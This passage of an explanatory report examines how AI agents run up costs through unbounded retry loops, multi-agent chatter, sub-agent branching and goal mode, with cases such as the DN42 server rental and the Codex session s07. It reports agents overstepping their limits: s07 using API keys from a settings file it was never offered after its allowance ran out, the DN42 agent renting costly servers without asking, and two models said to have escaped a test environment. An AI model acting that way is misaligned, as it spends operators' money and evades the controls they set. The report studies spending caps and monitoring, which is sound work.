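In the last stage, a language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code and discards cycles that look safe. Two of the researchers then independently check the remaining cycles.

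Hou and colleagues ran this procedure on 6,549 agent projects with more than 33 million lines of code. The scanner found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six had effective limits that the scanner could not recognise, such as a counter outside the loop or a toolkit's default of three iterations.

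The confirmed failures fall into six patterns. One project must appear under two of them, because the last column adds up to 48.

| Pattern | What repeats | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A failed or rejected step leads to another attempt | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | The model keeps requesting tools | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat | Agents keep answering one another | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop | A chain of steps leads back to its start | 9 | 8 |
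| Message re-entry | A message sends the agent through the same path again | 7 | 2 |
| Restarted agents | A controlling program, another agent or an evaluator starts the agent again | 5 | 4 |

Retries like those in the accounting case are the largest group, but they make up only a quarter of the total. Hou and colleagues judged that the loop could run up large charges and tie up the model service in 65 of the 68 cases, and that it could also fill the context window in 19. All their categories of harm involve exhausting a resource, so the results don't show how many loops could repeat a damaging change to outside data, as the accounting agent may have done.

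### A planner that retries until its output parses

Among the 17 retry failures is a planner in a project called LiteRAG. The planner asks a model for a plan and then parses the reply, which means converting the text into a structure that the rest of the program can use. A simplified version looks like this:

```
success = false
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = call_model(request for a plan)
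        try:
            plan = parse(reply)
            success = true
        on error:
            do nothing
    if plan is rejected:
        success = false
```

The inner loop repeats the model call until the program can parse a reply, discarding any parsing errors. Once a reply parses, the program checks the plan, and a rejection sets `success` back to false, which starts the outer loop again. Only an acceptable reply from the model can make `success` true and keep it true. The code sets no limit on attempts, time or tokens, though a developer could easily mistake `while not success` for a stopping rule.

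It is easy to see how such code gets through testing. Suppose that each attempt produces an acceptable plan with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.9, the first three attempts all fail in one run in a thousand, and the first ten all fail in one run in ten billion. The developer would almost never see more than a few retries, and a cap of ten attempts would almost never interrupt a planner that was working properly.

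Unlimited retries are dangerous when p is zero. The parser might expect a field that a new version of the model no longer writes, or every plan for the task might break a rule. The chance of failure is then 1 for any n, and the loop continues until something outside it intervenes. The accounting agent seems to have been in this position, since another attempt had no better chance than the last while the value stayed corrupt and the formatting tool could not handle it.

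A retry loop of this kind therefore tends to finish after a few attempts or not at all, so its developer doesn't need to choose the cap very carefully, and either ten or fifty would work. A limit for a whole task is harder to set, because a useful run can take five steps or five hundred.

### Limits on the wrong loop

LangChain limits an agent's steps with `max_iterations`, CrewAI with `max_iter`, OpenAI's Agents SDK with `max_turns` and LangGraph with a recursion limit. A "turn" in `max_turns` is one pass through the loop, whereas Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange.

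Two toolkits that offer such limits, LangGraph and AutoGen, account for 45 of the 68 failures. This may partly reflect how many projects use them. But both let developers create feedback through connections between steps or agents, and developers can easily set a limit without noticing which of those connections it covers.

A limit on an inner loop can fail to stop the outer loop from repeating indefinitely, as with the drafting agent and its checker. If the accounting firm had allowed 20 turns per attempt to repair a record, and a checking program had started a new attempt whenever the record was still wrong, the agent could have made its 15,000 calls in 750 attempts without exceeding the limit. A second cap of five attempts per record would have held the total to 100 calls, or about $330 at the average price per call.

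The opposite mistake is also possible. The scaffold described earlier, which answers an empty reply with a corrective instruction, is part of a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. Its loop runs inside a single function, which calls the model until it gets a usable answer. A limit outside the function that counts how often the program enters it would count one step, whether the function calls the model once or a thousand times.

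A turn limit can itself cause retries. When a run exceeds `max_turns`, OpenAI's toolkit raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception. If the surrounding program retries after every exception, it will start a new run with a full allowance of turns.

Hou and colleagues want toolkits to enforce default budgets wherever feedback arises, carry those budgets across nested agents, and warn developers about cycles that no limit covers. They advise developers to cap every agent run, add caps and time limits to retries, and restrict the size of the record. Retries need their own cap because a limit that suits a long task is too loose for a single failed step. An agent with 500 turns for a whole ledger could spend them all on one corrupted value, at a cost of nearly $1,700 at the accounting agent's average price.

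### How common the defect is

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those scanned. This is the minimum share of the sample with the defect, and the true share is probably higher. It is not an estimate of how many agents have the defect.

The scanner reads only Python and supports eight toolkits. It handles custom schedulers and other home-made control code poorly, and it is not designed to detect an agent that stays within its limits while achieving nothing. The step that uses GPT-5.5 also discards some real failures. In three runs on the same 340 cycles, GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and three other models kept between 41 and 54.

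The researchers also tested two simpler methods on the 264 projects with suspicious cycles. OpenAI's coding agent Codex examined each project as a whole, and separately a model read the files one at a time. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and the file-by-file method found 23, both with many more false alarms than the scanner. The comparison favours the scanner because the other methods were judged against its own confirmed findings, but it also revealed seven failures that the scanner had missed. The researchers did not run the simpler methods on the other 6,285 projects, so the comparison could not reveal failures that the scanner missed there.

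The sample also differs from the software that companies run in private, because it consists of public projects that at least one user of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred. Hou and colleagues left out tutorials and isolated examples, but a public project may still have few users or none. The scan can't show whether a bank's private agent, for example, was reviewed more carefully than most of these projects or written in a hurry by a team that never expected anyone else to read the code.

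The scan identified code that could loop without limit, but it didn't count accidents. How often such code runs away depends on how often something like the corrupted null value occurs and how soon anyone notices. As evidence that loops happen in practice, Hou and colleagues cite complaints from developers. In one from 2024, a CrewAI user reported that letting agents delegate work to each other had led to an infinite loop. In another, from 2026, a LangGraph agent kept looping until the recursion limit stopped it.

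## The DN42 scan: an agent that could rent servers

The accounting agent ran up its bill through thousands of paid calls. An agent that can rent servers needs far fewer calls to do the same, because a server costs money every hour until somebody turns it off. In May 2026, an agent with full access to an AWS account rented servers to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. After about a day, its operator reported a bill of $6,531.30.

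The main account of the incident is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). Lan Tian, a member of the network, published the agent's messages and the members' chat logs with light edits. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls on agents' tool calls, warns that outsiders can't easily check the story. The agent's original request is behind a sign-in, and the operator's email about the bill is missing from the public archive.

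The operator is the only source for the size of the bill, and was asking for donations at the time. One member suspected a scam on the first morning. But the operator later reported that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894, and someone inventing a debt would have had little reason to say that.

### From a registration request to five servers

DN42 lets people practise running a network the way internet providers do, using the same routing methods on private addresses. Newcomers read a guide and submit a pull request, a proposed change to the network's shared registry. On 9 May the agent, under the name JertLinc3522, asked an administrator to submit the request for it. It said that its user wanted "an index of the network" and that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The deadline was the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Members told it to read the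 guide and ask its owner for permission.

The operator gave permission, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance that quotes Lan Tian's account at length. Later that day the agent submitted its own pull request, proposing to scan the network every hour by sending requests to addresses to see which machines and services respond. Many DN42 members don't object to scans if the person running them announces them first, lets others opt out and keeps the rate reasonable. The agent proposed a combined rate of 100 gigabits per second, while members' connections typically carry 0.1 to 1.

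For the scan, the agent chose five AWS servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand), according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026).

The plan could not have worked at any price. The agent wanted to cover a block of about 2¹²⁰ addresses. A single standard subnet within that block has 2⁶⁴. The smallest ping, a message that asks a machine to reply, takes 384 bits in this address system, so 100 gigabits per second allows about 260 million pings a second. One subnet would then take

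2⁶⁴ / (2.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or more than 2,000 years, and the block contains 2⁵⁶ such subnets. A DN42 member made a similar estimate in the chat.

A useful scan would try only the addresses that members use. Suppose there were 10,000 of them and the agent tested 1,000 services on each, sending 60 bytes per test. That is 4.8 gigabits, which a connection of 10 megabits per second could send in eight minutes. Members therefore estimated that a rented machine costing $5 a month would have been enough.

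The agent rented the servers before it had any connection to DN42, then repeatedly reminded the maintainers that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". The maintainers had not accepted the pull request when the operator stopped the agent, so the servers probably never scanned DN42. The agent could have deleted the servers and recreated them after approval. The cost was in its context, but it used this information only to urge the maintainers to hurry.

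The assigned task is enough to explain the agent's behaviour. The agent followed its rule about repositories, asked for permission when told to, and did not try to bypass the maintainers' refusal. But it failed to question whether the task was feasible or worth the money, a tendency that some commentators have connected with research on "blind goal-directedness".

### How the set-up multiplied

Five servers do not account for a bill of this size. At $2.50 an hour each, a rough figure for this kind of machine, they would cost $300 a day. The load balancers and other services would add to that, but the reported bill was more than twenty times the servers' daily cost.

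According to Kelly, the operator's explanation was that the agent had deployed the same CloudFormation template many times. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates everything described in a template, and AWS calls the result a stack. Each new stack duplicated the servers, load balancers and functions.

Reapplying an unchanged template to an existing CloudFormation stack normally changes nothing, so the operation is idempotent in the sense used earlier for retries. But if the agent creates a new stack under another name, it gets a second copy of everything in the template. The stack name therefore works like an idempotency key, and the duplicates suggest that the agent kept changing it or deployed the template in several AWS regions.

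It is unclear why the agent kept deploying the template. It may have been responding to errors, revising its plan after members' comments, or losing track of what it had already created. Unlike the accounting agent's corrections, these deployments succeeded, so a cap on failed attempts would not have stopped them. Requiring the agent to list its existing stacks before creating another might have prevented them.

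The number of copies is also uncertain. One member spoke of 30 servers, which would mean six copies. At $2.50 an hour each, 30 servers would cost $1,800 for a full day, so most of the bill would have come from other services and outgoing traffic. Without an itemised bill, the repeated template is a plausible but unproven main cause.

### Why nothing stopped the spending

The agent's AWS credential could create any resource and had no spending limit. The restriction the agent mentioned in its first message applied to code in repositories, so it asked permission to submit a few lines of text to a registry but could rent 240 processors without asking. The key's expiry date limited the damage in principle, but a week at the same daily rate would have cost about $45,700.

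The operator noticed only when charges reached their credit card. AWS's cost reports can run up to 24 hours behind actual use, according to InfoQ, and its alert service, AWS Budgets, relies on the same late data. According to AWS's manual, quoted by Kelly, Budgets updates at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart.

The DN42 bill averaged about $272 an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour delay in the alert costs about $2,200 and a twelve-hour delay about $3,300, and lowering the alert threshold barely changes this. The AI-assisted blog post recommends a $50 monthly budget with an email alert at $25. The agent would have spent $25 in under six minutes, but the email might have arrived many hours later. The post acknowledges that the alert would not stop the agent, but says it would warn the operator before the bill reached $6,531. That is doubtful, because the billing data can be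 up to a day old.

AWS Budgets can also act automatically, for instance by blocking new resources once spending passes a threshold. This would have prevented further copies of the stack, but only after the delayed spending data arrived, and it would not have turned off servers that were already running.

Nobody has shown that the operator had set up any alert. Kelly therefore treats the incident as evidence that no effective control was in place, and bases the argument against budget alerts on AWS's description of the delay.

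CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions in an account, records the launch of a server within minutes. An operator can set an alert for when someone launches a large server or creates a new stack, without waiting for AWS to calculate the cost. If such an alert had reached the DN42 operator after ten minutes, the bill would have been about $45 at the average rate, though the operator would still have had to be awake and ready to act.

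A restriction on the agent's credential works without anyone watching. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends policies that stop agents' accounts from renting expensive types of server. Such a policy would have blocked all five servers the agent chose. It would not have stopped the agent from renting a hundred small ones, so the operator would also need a quota, which caps the total amount of a resource in an account. AWS checks both the policy and the quota when the agent requests a server, but neither tracks what a particular run has already spent, which is one reason to add a spending cap for each run.

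Many companies control agents' costs with software that counts tokens or the price of model calls. Such software would have missed the DN42 charges, which came from what the tool calls created. AWS announced budgets for AI spending and an estimated cost for each agent around the start of December 2026, according to Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*. These tools could help in a case like this only if they count ordinary servers that an agent rents.

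Spending data can also be wrong. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) describes faulty AWS alerts on 17 July. One customer, who normally paid about five cents a month for a single unused storage area, was told they owed $2.5 billion. If an operator had set such alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown, the billing error could have taken down a working service. An alert based on server launches would not have relied on the faulty figures.

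### What the members of DN42 added

No attacker started the incident, but people soon tried to make it more expensive. Lan Tian writes that once the agent had revealed its scanning plan, members reached a "silent consensus" to waste its tokens and AWS resources.

DN42 members asked the agent to calculate how long its scan would take. They also asked for a way to opt out, and the exchange strayed so far from that request that the agent built a website listing members' "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent the agent to a tarpit, a site that generates endless meaningless text to waste the resources of automated readers. The agent reported that the page contained only random words. Lan Tian's post also has a section on wasting the account's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for.

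The members were not responsible for the agent's choice of five oversized servers, because it made that choice before they agreed to waste its resources. The tokens they wasted would appear on the AWS bill only if the agent's model ran through the same AWS account. Any extra outgoing traffic would appear there either way, but nobody has published how much there was.

The members may also have kept the agent busy for longer, but this probably added little to the cost, because servers are billed by the hour whether the agent is calculating, chatting or doing nothing. The operator was not watching and stopped the agent only when the card charges appeared. If the members had ignored the agent, the servers would probably have kept running until then. By speeding up the spending, the members may have brought the charges to the operator's attention sooner.

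The main uncertainty is when and why the agent repeated its deployments. The members' requests could account for much of the bill if the agent reapplied its template whenever a member asked for a change, but for almost none of it if the agent made most of the copies before they intervened or for other reasons. Comparing a timestamped list of deployments with the chat logs would resolve this. The operator's account could have provided that list, but the public discussion relied on the operator's summary.

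The DN42 members could keep the agent busy with ordinary comments because it treated strangers' requests as part of its job. An operator whose account had a spending cap would have lost little money to the same prank.

### Who was to blame

The operator blamed the agent, concluding that "next time a better agent is needed", and argued that they deserved a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. An email to DN42's mailing list, apparently from the operator, asked for cryptocurrency donations, but the members refused.

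The operator's complaint has some merit. About two months earlier, another agent had submitted a correct registration request to DN42, although its network never came online. A more capable agent might have read the guide, done the arithmetic or asked how much the operator wanted to spend. But the operator could only find out whether an agent was good enough by running it, and a better agent with the same key could still, on rare occasions, make a mistake of any size.

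The operator seems to have partly accepted this. After stopping the agent, they asked the maintainers to accept the pull request and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key could have prevented another large bill. The scanning limit would have protected DN42's members but would not have reduced the operator's bill, because an idle server costs as much as a busy one. Kelly notes that nobody has shown that the operator took either measure.

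The AI-assisted blog post blames the operator for running the agent unsupervised. This is partly fair, since the operator supplied both the task and the unlimited key. The post also claims that training makes models choose the most expensive defensible reading of a goal "every time", which a single incident can't establish.

Others blame AWS. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work there, argued that the company should make billing at least "semi realtime". He was commenting on a different case, in which attackers stole keys from a small agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 of model use in a day. Delayed billing therefore also harms customers whose own agents didn't cause the charges. AWS says the delay occurs because time passes between when a customer uses a resource and when that use is billed.

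Faster billing would have shortened the DN42 incident, but the operator could have prevented it with tools AWS already offered. A beginner may not know these tools exist, and the operator has to set them up before the agent starts. AWS later waived about 71% of the charge, but customers can't count on a waiver to limit their bill.

DN42's members banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

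## Agents that start or answer other agents

DN42's members kept an agent busy by writing to it, and another agent can do the same for as long as its own scaffold keeps running it. Systems with several agents multiply work in two ways. The agents may answer each other without end, or one agent may start several more, which then start others.

### Replies and branches

Suppose an analysis agent asks a checking agent to confirm a figure. The checker asks where the figure came from, the analyst explains and asks for confirmation again, and the checker requests a change. Each reply is a separate run of only a few steps, so a limit on steps per run never stops the exchange.

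The length of such an exchange depends on how often a message draws an answer. If each message draws one reply with probability r, the exchange averages

1/(1 − r)

messages. That is 10 messages when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, and when r is 1 the exchange never ends. A language model produces some output every time a scaffold calls it, so r will be close to 1 unless the scaffold gives the agent a way to stay silent. Group chats are worse. If four agents all answer every message, each message draws three replies, and the tenth round alone contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 messages.

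Branching needs no conversation. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. If every agent starts b more, down to depth d, the total is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 5 and d = 4, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. If each agent takes a minute to start its five, the last 625 begin work four minutes after the first. Most of the agents are always in the last generation, so lowering the depth limit by one cuts the total to 156, and raising it by one increases the total to 3,906.

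A cap on each agent is much weaker than a cap on their total. At 20 steps apiece, 781 agents can take 15,620 steps without any of them exceeding its limit. The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research body, makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Hou and colleagues recommend a budget carried across nested agents, which would limit the total however the agents branched.

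A fault of this kind affected Codex users in June 2026, some of whom found that a single message used up their whole allowance. *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to several overlapping faults. Codex was splitting tasks abnormally, which created extra sub-tasks, running automatic code reviews too often, and repeatedly retrying work in the background. Some of the apparent use was a counting error, so it is hard to tell how much of the drain came from the extra sub-tasks. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and reset users' allowances twice in 48 hours.

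*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that one Codex prompt started 826 child tasks and cost an estimated $78,000, but the story can't be traced to a first-hand account.

### The $47,000 conversation

The most repeated story about agents answering each other dates from 2025. Four agents were researching market data when two of them began exchanging messages, which went on for 11 days and cost $47,000. One sent a request for help, the other replied with a request for clarification, and neither could end the exchange.

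The engineer Teja Kusireddy first published the account in the online magazine Towards AI, according to Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*. The news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025, according to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a summary in a collection of case studies, attributes the account to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and warns that the text is promotional. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed version of the first-person account reposted by Data Party THU, still contains the promotional material, including a mock-up of a tool that sets cost limits automatically.

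The reported figures are inconsistent. Nearly every version gives the same weekly costs: $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the headline figure. They also cover four weeks, although the loop supedly ran for 11 days. The reposted version says the bill "ultimately" came to $47,000, which could mean that spending continued after the fourth week. At that week's rate, the remaining $21,342 would take another eight days to spend. But ZenML says the whole $47,000 accumulated over four weeks and the team stopped the agents in the fourth.

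The costs also grew too fast for one conversation. At a steady pace, the quadratic cost of rereading would put the weekly costs over four weeks in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Once the record filled the context window, the weekly cost should stop growing. The reported weekly costs rose sevenfold, sevenfold again and then threefold. Many conversations that started at different times could produce that growth. So could a growing number of users, which the team reportedly believed was the cause.

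An 11-day conversation could in principle cost $47,000. Anhaia lists a price of $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a call that reads 200,000 tokens costs 60 cents. With no discount for cached text, reaching $47,000 would take about 78,000 such calls, or one every 12 seconds for 11 days. Two agents taking turns could barely keep up that pace, and several conversations at once would reach the total more easily.

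The retellings differ on other points too. The team learned of the loss from the monthly invoice in Anhaia's version and from a dashboard in Rapid Flow Automation's, while in the reposted account the team watched the bill climb. freeCodeCamp places the loop around November 2025, the month in which Tech Startups reported it. TinyFish places it in January and has an engineer named "Artie" Deadlock, who is presumably fictional, tell the story. Anhaia promotes a guide to building agents and Rapid Flow Automation builds them for clients, so both have a reason to tell a cautionary tale. Despite the retellings, the story remains one unverified account from a company with a product to sell, so $47,000 is not a reliable measure of what such a loop costs.

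There is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the bill, because Hou and colleagues found 14 multi-agent chats in public code that had no effective limit. Anhaia explains that such a chat can continue indefinitely because each reply counts as legitimate work and the agents have no shared record showing that they have answered the user's question.

The retellings differ on details that affect which remedy would work. Anhaia recommends stopping an agent when it sends the same request twice, and says the checking agent kept asking its partner to "please clarify section 3.2" in effectively the same words. In Rapid Flow Automation's version, the analysis agent expanded its work each time, so this rule could miss the loop, just as it can miss a single agent's reworded retries. A spending cap would work in either version. Spread evenly over 11 days, $47,000 is about $178 an hour, so a $50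 cap on the conversation would have ended it in about 17 minutes.

### One prompt and 3.57 billion tokens

A run from November 2026 has better evidence, though this also comes from the people who ran the agent. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that a single prompt ran for 23 hours and used 3,567,236,645 tokens. Twenty-two long-lived "teammates", sub-agents that stay available for further work, used 2.34 billion of them, about two thirds of the total and an average of 106 million each. The main agent and any other sub-agents used the remaining 1.23 billion.

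Most of this was probably the agent rereading old text. In rulestack's earlier figures, the same agent's median run used 79.8 million tokens, 97% of them read from the cache. The 23-hour run was about 45 times as large. If the proportion held, about 3.46 billion of its tokens were read from the cache and about 107 million were not. At $5 per million tokens, with a 90% discount for cached text, the run would cost roughly $2,300, plus a premium for output. Without the discount, it would cost nearly $18,000.

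A teammate could have used 106 million tokens while behaving normally. At an average context of 200,000 tokens, that would take about 530 calls, or one about every two and a half minutes over 23 hours. Many ordinary coding sessions make calls more often than that.

How long each teammate runs affects the cost more than how many there are. The 500-step agent in the earlier example read about 250 million tokens. If ten short-lived sub-agents split those steps equally, each starting with an empty record, they would read about 25 million in total, so splitting up a task can save a lot of money. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, points out that each extra agent also repeats some of the work, which reduces the saving. Most of the saving is lost with a long-lived teammate, because it starts its tenth assignment by rereading the previous nine.

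Other users' measurements show how rereading old text comes to dominate longer sessions. In Ward (2026), *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, a fairly short planning run processed 9.9 million tokens, of which 8.7 million were cache reads. Saving new text to the cache still cost more than rereading old text, because the provider charged extra for saving and a tenth of the normal rate for rereading. baarse's *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor* describes a much longer job, in which cached input was about 75.5 times uncached input. Even at a tenth of the price, rereading cost more than seven times as much as the new input.

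Long contexts are especially expensive when agents message each other, because the model has to process the recipient's whole context before it can answer. If that context is 500,000 tokens long, replying "OK" to a one-line message costs $2.50 at $5 per million tokens, or about 25 cents if the context is still in the cache.

*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes what happened when the team behind SoluTerminal, an app for running coding agents side by side, let its own agents message one another with few restrictions. Over eight days in November, the agents exchanged about 7,800 messages, and some of them were just repeating things to each other. Turns started by another agent's message took 57% of the team's Claude spending, measured in weighted tokens, while turns started by a person took about 20%. The median turn started by an agent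 ran on a context of about 500,000 tokens.

The team had also slowed down. It went from merging 33 code changes a day to about 12, and the median time from first draft to merge rose from 1.1 hours to 13.6. An internal review attributed the slowdown to agents waiting for another agent's permission and to long freezes of the main copy of the code. A disk fault and a day of filming in the same week make the comparison less reliable. The team has since replaced some of the messages with a lock, a simple program that lets one agent at a time use a shared machine. An agent can now request the machine without triggering a model call by another agent.

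Agents can use most of a system's tokens checking each other's work, even when the system finishes normally. *Tokenomics* (Shihab, 2026) analysed 30 programming tasks in ChatDev, a system that divides software development among several agents. The code review stage, in which agents go over the code repeatedly, used 59.4% of the tokens on average. Those tokens weren't necessarily wasted, since review can be worth the tokens it uses if it catches errors.

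### When a large bill is an accident

Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source agent OpenClaw, deliberately ran up a bill nearly 28 times the size of the one in the $47,000 story. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026), his team of three used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, in 7.6 million requests from about 100 Codex agents. Their average daily usage was over five times that of rulestack's 23-hour run. His employer, OpenAI, paid the bill, which was $1,305,088.81 at list price and would have been about $300,000 without a faster, more expensive mode.

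Spending is accidental if the person paying didn't want it, didn't notice it in time to stop it, or kept paying after the work had stopped making progress. The size of the bill and the number of agents don't make it an accident. Running several agents at once is fairly common, and Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more at some point each week.

Steinberger's month of spending passes the first two tests. He described it as research into how people would develop software if tokens cost nothing, and he posted the bill himself. The agents were reviewing proposed changes, looking for security flaws and writing fixes, so at least some of the work was progressing. One reader objected that the money would pay for 70 senior engineers, but that is a complaint about value, and a person can knowingly overpay.

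An accident could still be hidden in his total. He was spending about $43,500 a day on average, so a loop that wasted $47,000 would have added about one more day of spending.

The accounting agent and the DN42 scan were accidents on all three counts. rulestack's run is harder to classify, because it's impossible to tell from a token count whether the 22 teammates were finishing useful work or mostly keeping one another informed. SoluTerminal's spending was partly accidental. The team wanted its agents to coordinate but had no use for the repeated messages, and it learned what share of the money went on such exchanges only when it asked its agents to investigate.

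The answer can also depend on whose money it is. *Tokenmaxxing is dead, long live tokenmaxxing* (theahura, 2026) reports that Meta linked staff evaluations to how many tokens each person used. It also cites a friend of the writer at the company, who said employees would set two agents talking to each other. This account is second-hand, but it describes almost the same exchange as the $47,000 story. The employees knew about the conversation and wanted it, while Meta was paying for a conversation that served no purpose. A cap on the length of each conversation would not have helped much, since an employee who needed a higher token count could start another.

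## Coding agents told to continue until the work is done

A single agent can run as long as two agents in conversation if its scaffold restarts it whenever it stops. Codex normally waits for the user once the model replies without a tool call, but at the end of April 2026 OpenAI added a `/goal` command that removes this wait. According to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), the scaffold inserts a prompt at the end of each turn, and Codex keeps looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget.

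The "goal" is the user's task. Neither way of ending the run is an effective limit. The first depends on the model's output. The second is a budget, which Vaughan (2026) warns in *Goal Mode* is only advisory, because a fast model can overshoot it before the scaffold inserts the instruction to wrap up.

### The program that used paid keys

In July 2026, a developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112 split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), dev112 reports that one session, s07, used up its subscription allowance and then wrote Python programs that called OpenAI's API, which lets software use a model and charges by the token. The programs took the API key from `.env`, a settings file for the developer's own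 application.

They made 1,917 requests on 19 July and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They also called Google's Gemini with a second key from the same file, but dev112 can't separate the cost of those calls from that of the application's normal use.

The work seems to have been progressing, so this wasn't a runaway loop. Requests averaged about 32,000 tokens and 24 cents. While s07 waited for early results, it wrote the program for the next stage, which would not start until the previous stage had produced all 1,367 results. The spending was an accident because dev112 had not planned to use the paid API.

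Codex's log of its requests to the model contained only subscription traffic, because the paid calls came from a Python program that Codex had started. The program read the key and contacted the API itself. dev112 found the charges on the billing page, though anyone reading along could have noticed s07 writing the programs, which the saved transcript shows. OpenAI can also log API requests, but that logging was off for this project and does not work retroactively.

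The subscription limit stopped the Codex session but didn't affect the API, which OpenAI bills separately. For the API, dev112 had set a monthly spending limit of $600, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 cap on automatic top-ups. July's bill still came to $812.47. Three top-ups during the incident charged $329.25 to the card and were, on their own, well within the top-up cap. dev112 can't see how OpenAI implements the limit but concludes that these settings acted as "notifications rather than circuit breakers". OpenAI's support desk confirmed that it bills such calls as API use. OpenAI staff later wrote that they were reviewing the case, and closed the thread without explaining the limit.

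A hard limit of $600 would have saved only about $212, less than half of the day's spending, and it could have cut off the developer's application along with the agent. Giving the agent a separate key with its own budget would avoid both problems.

### A search for resources, or an ordinary script

One reading of the case is that s07 looked for resources to get around a limit. By dev112's account, the session lost one way of paying for its work and built another. It used keys that nobody had offered it, from a file several folders above its working folder. Its first program could already switch between OpenAI and Google, and it checked that it could find OpenAI's server on the network. These actions all kept the work going, much like the imagined agent opening a second account after its operator cuts off its budget.

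dev112 also compares the case with an incident on 11 July, when two models got out of an OpenAI test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that s07 ran on.

In the other reading, the brief and the keys are enough to explain what s07 did. The brief included an instruction to keep working and a ban on using the ChatGPT website, but it didn't cover the API. A programmer with more than a thousand images to analyse would normally write a script that sends them to a model and reads its key from `.env`. That file held keys for two providers, which may be the only reason the program could use both. Another forum member had seen Codex switch between ways of connecting to GitHub when one failed, which users generally welcome. s07 also didn't hide what it was doing, since it wrote in its progress notes that it was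 waiting for API responses.

In the forum discussion, dev112 says that s07 wrote the programs straight after the limit message. But the line numbers in the post place the first program at the start of the saved transcript and the limit message at the end, more than 4,400 lines later. If the transcript is in order, s07 chose the paid API while it still had some allowance left, so that message can't have prompted the choice. It's also hard to see how Codex could have written anything after using up the allowance its model ran on. dev112's account could still be right if s07 had reached an earlier limit that the published excerpts leave out.

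Someone could have tested the two interpretations by removing the keys and watching whether s07 waited or looked for other keys. dev112 sensibly stopped the sessions and replaced the keys instead.

On both readings, the model was at fault for starting paid work without asking. dev112 had expected it to ask because Claude Code always had. The scaffold was also at fault. When the allowance ran out, Codex asked a human to choose between waiting and continuing through the API, but the Python programs bypassed that question. They could read the key and reach the internet, so in dev112's words "nothing in the stack distinguishes can from may". The service then allowed the bill to exceed $600.

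Which remedy to trust depends on why s07 acted as it did. dev112's briefs now forbid paid calls and tell the agent to record its progress and stop when it reaches a limit. These instructions should be enough if s07 was only filling a gap in its earlier ones, but they might fail if it was looking for ways around a limit. Withholding the keys from the agent would work in either case.

### Waiting by checking again and again

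Goal mode can use even more tokens when the agent has nothing to do but wait. An agent waiting for a test or a sub-agent to finish can end its turn and let the scaffold notify it, which uses no tokens until the result arrives. It can also poll, or repeatedly check whether the result is ready. Polling takes little compute in ordinary software, but each check by an agent is a model call that processes the whole context again.

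Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, published in September 2026, explains how version 0.154 of Codex pushed agents into polling. In goal mode, the scaffold restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, so ending a turn brought no pause. The scaffold counted an agent as waiting only if the model had checked a running process. It provided a tool for pausing, `clock.sleep`, only to GPT-6 Astra, so by default any other model had little choice but to check again.

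In one session, an agent waiting for its sub-agents restarted 173 times in 48 minutes. Each restart reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. At 300,000 per restart, that is about 52 million tokens, and the restarts showed only that the sub-agents were still working. The loop ended when the model provider refused further requests. A program that doubled its wait after each check, starting from one second, would have checked 11 times in the same period.

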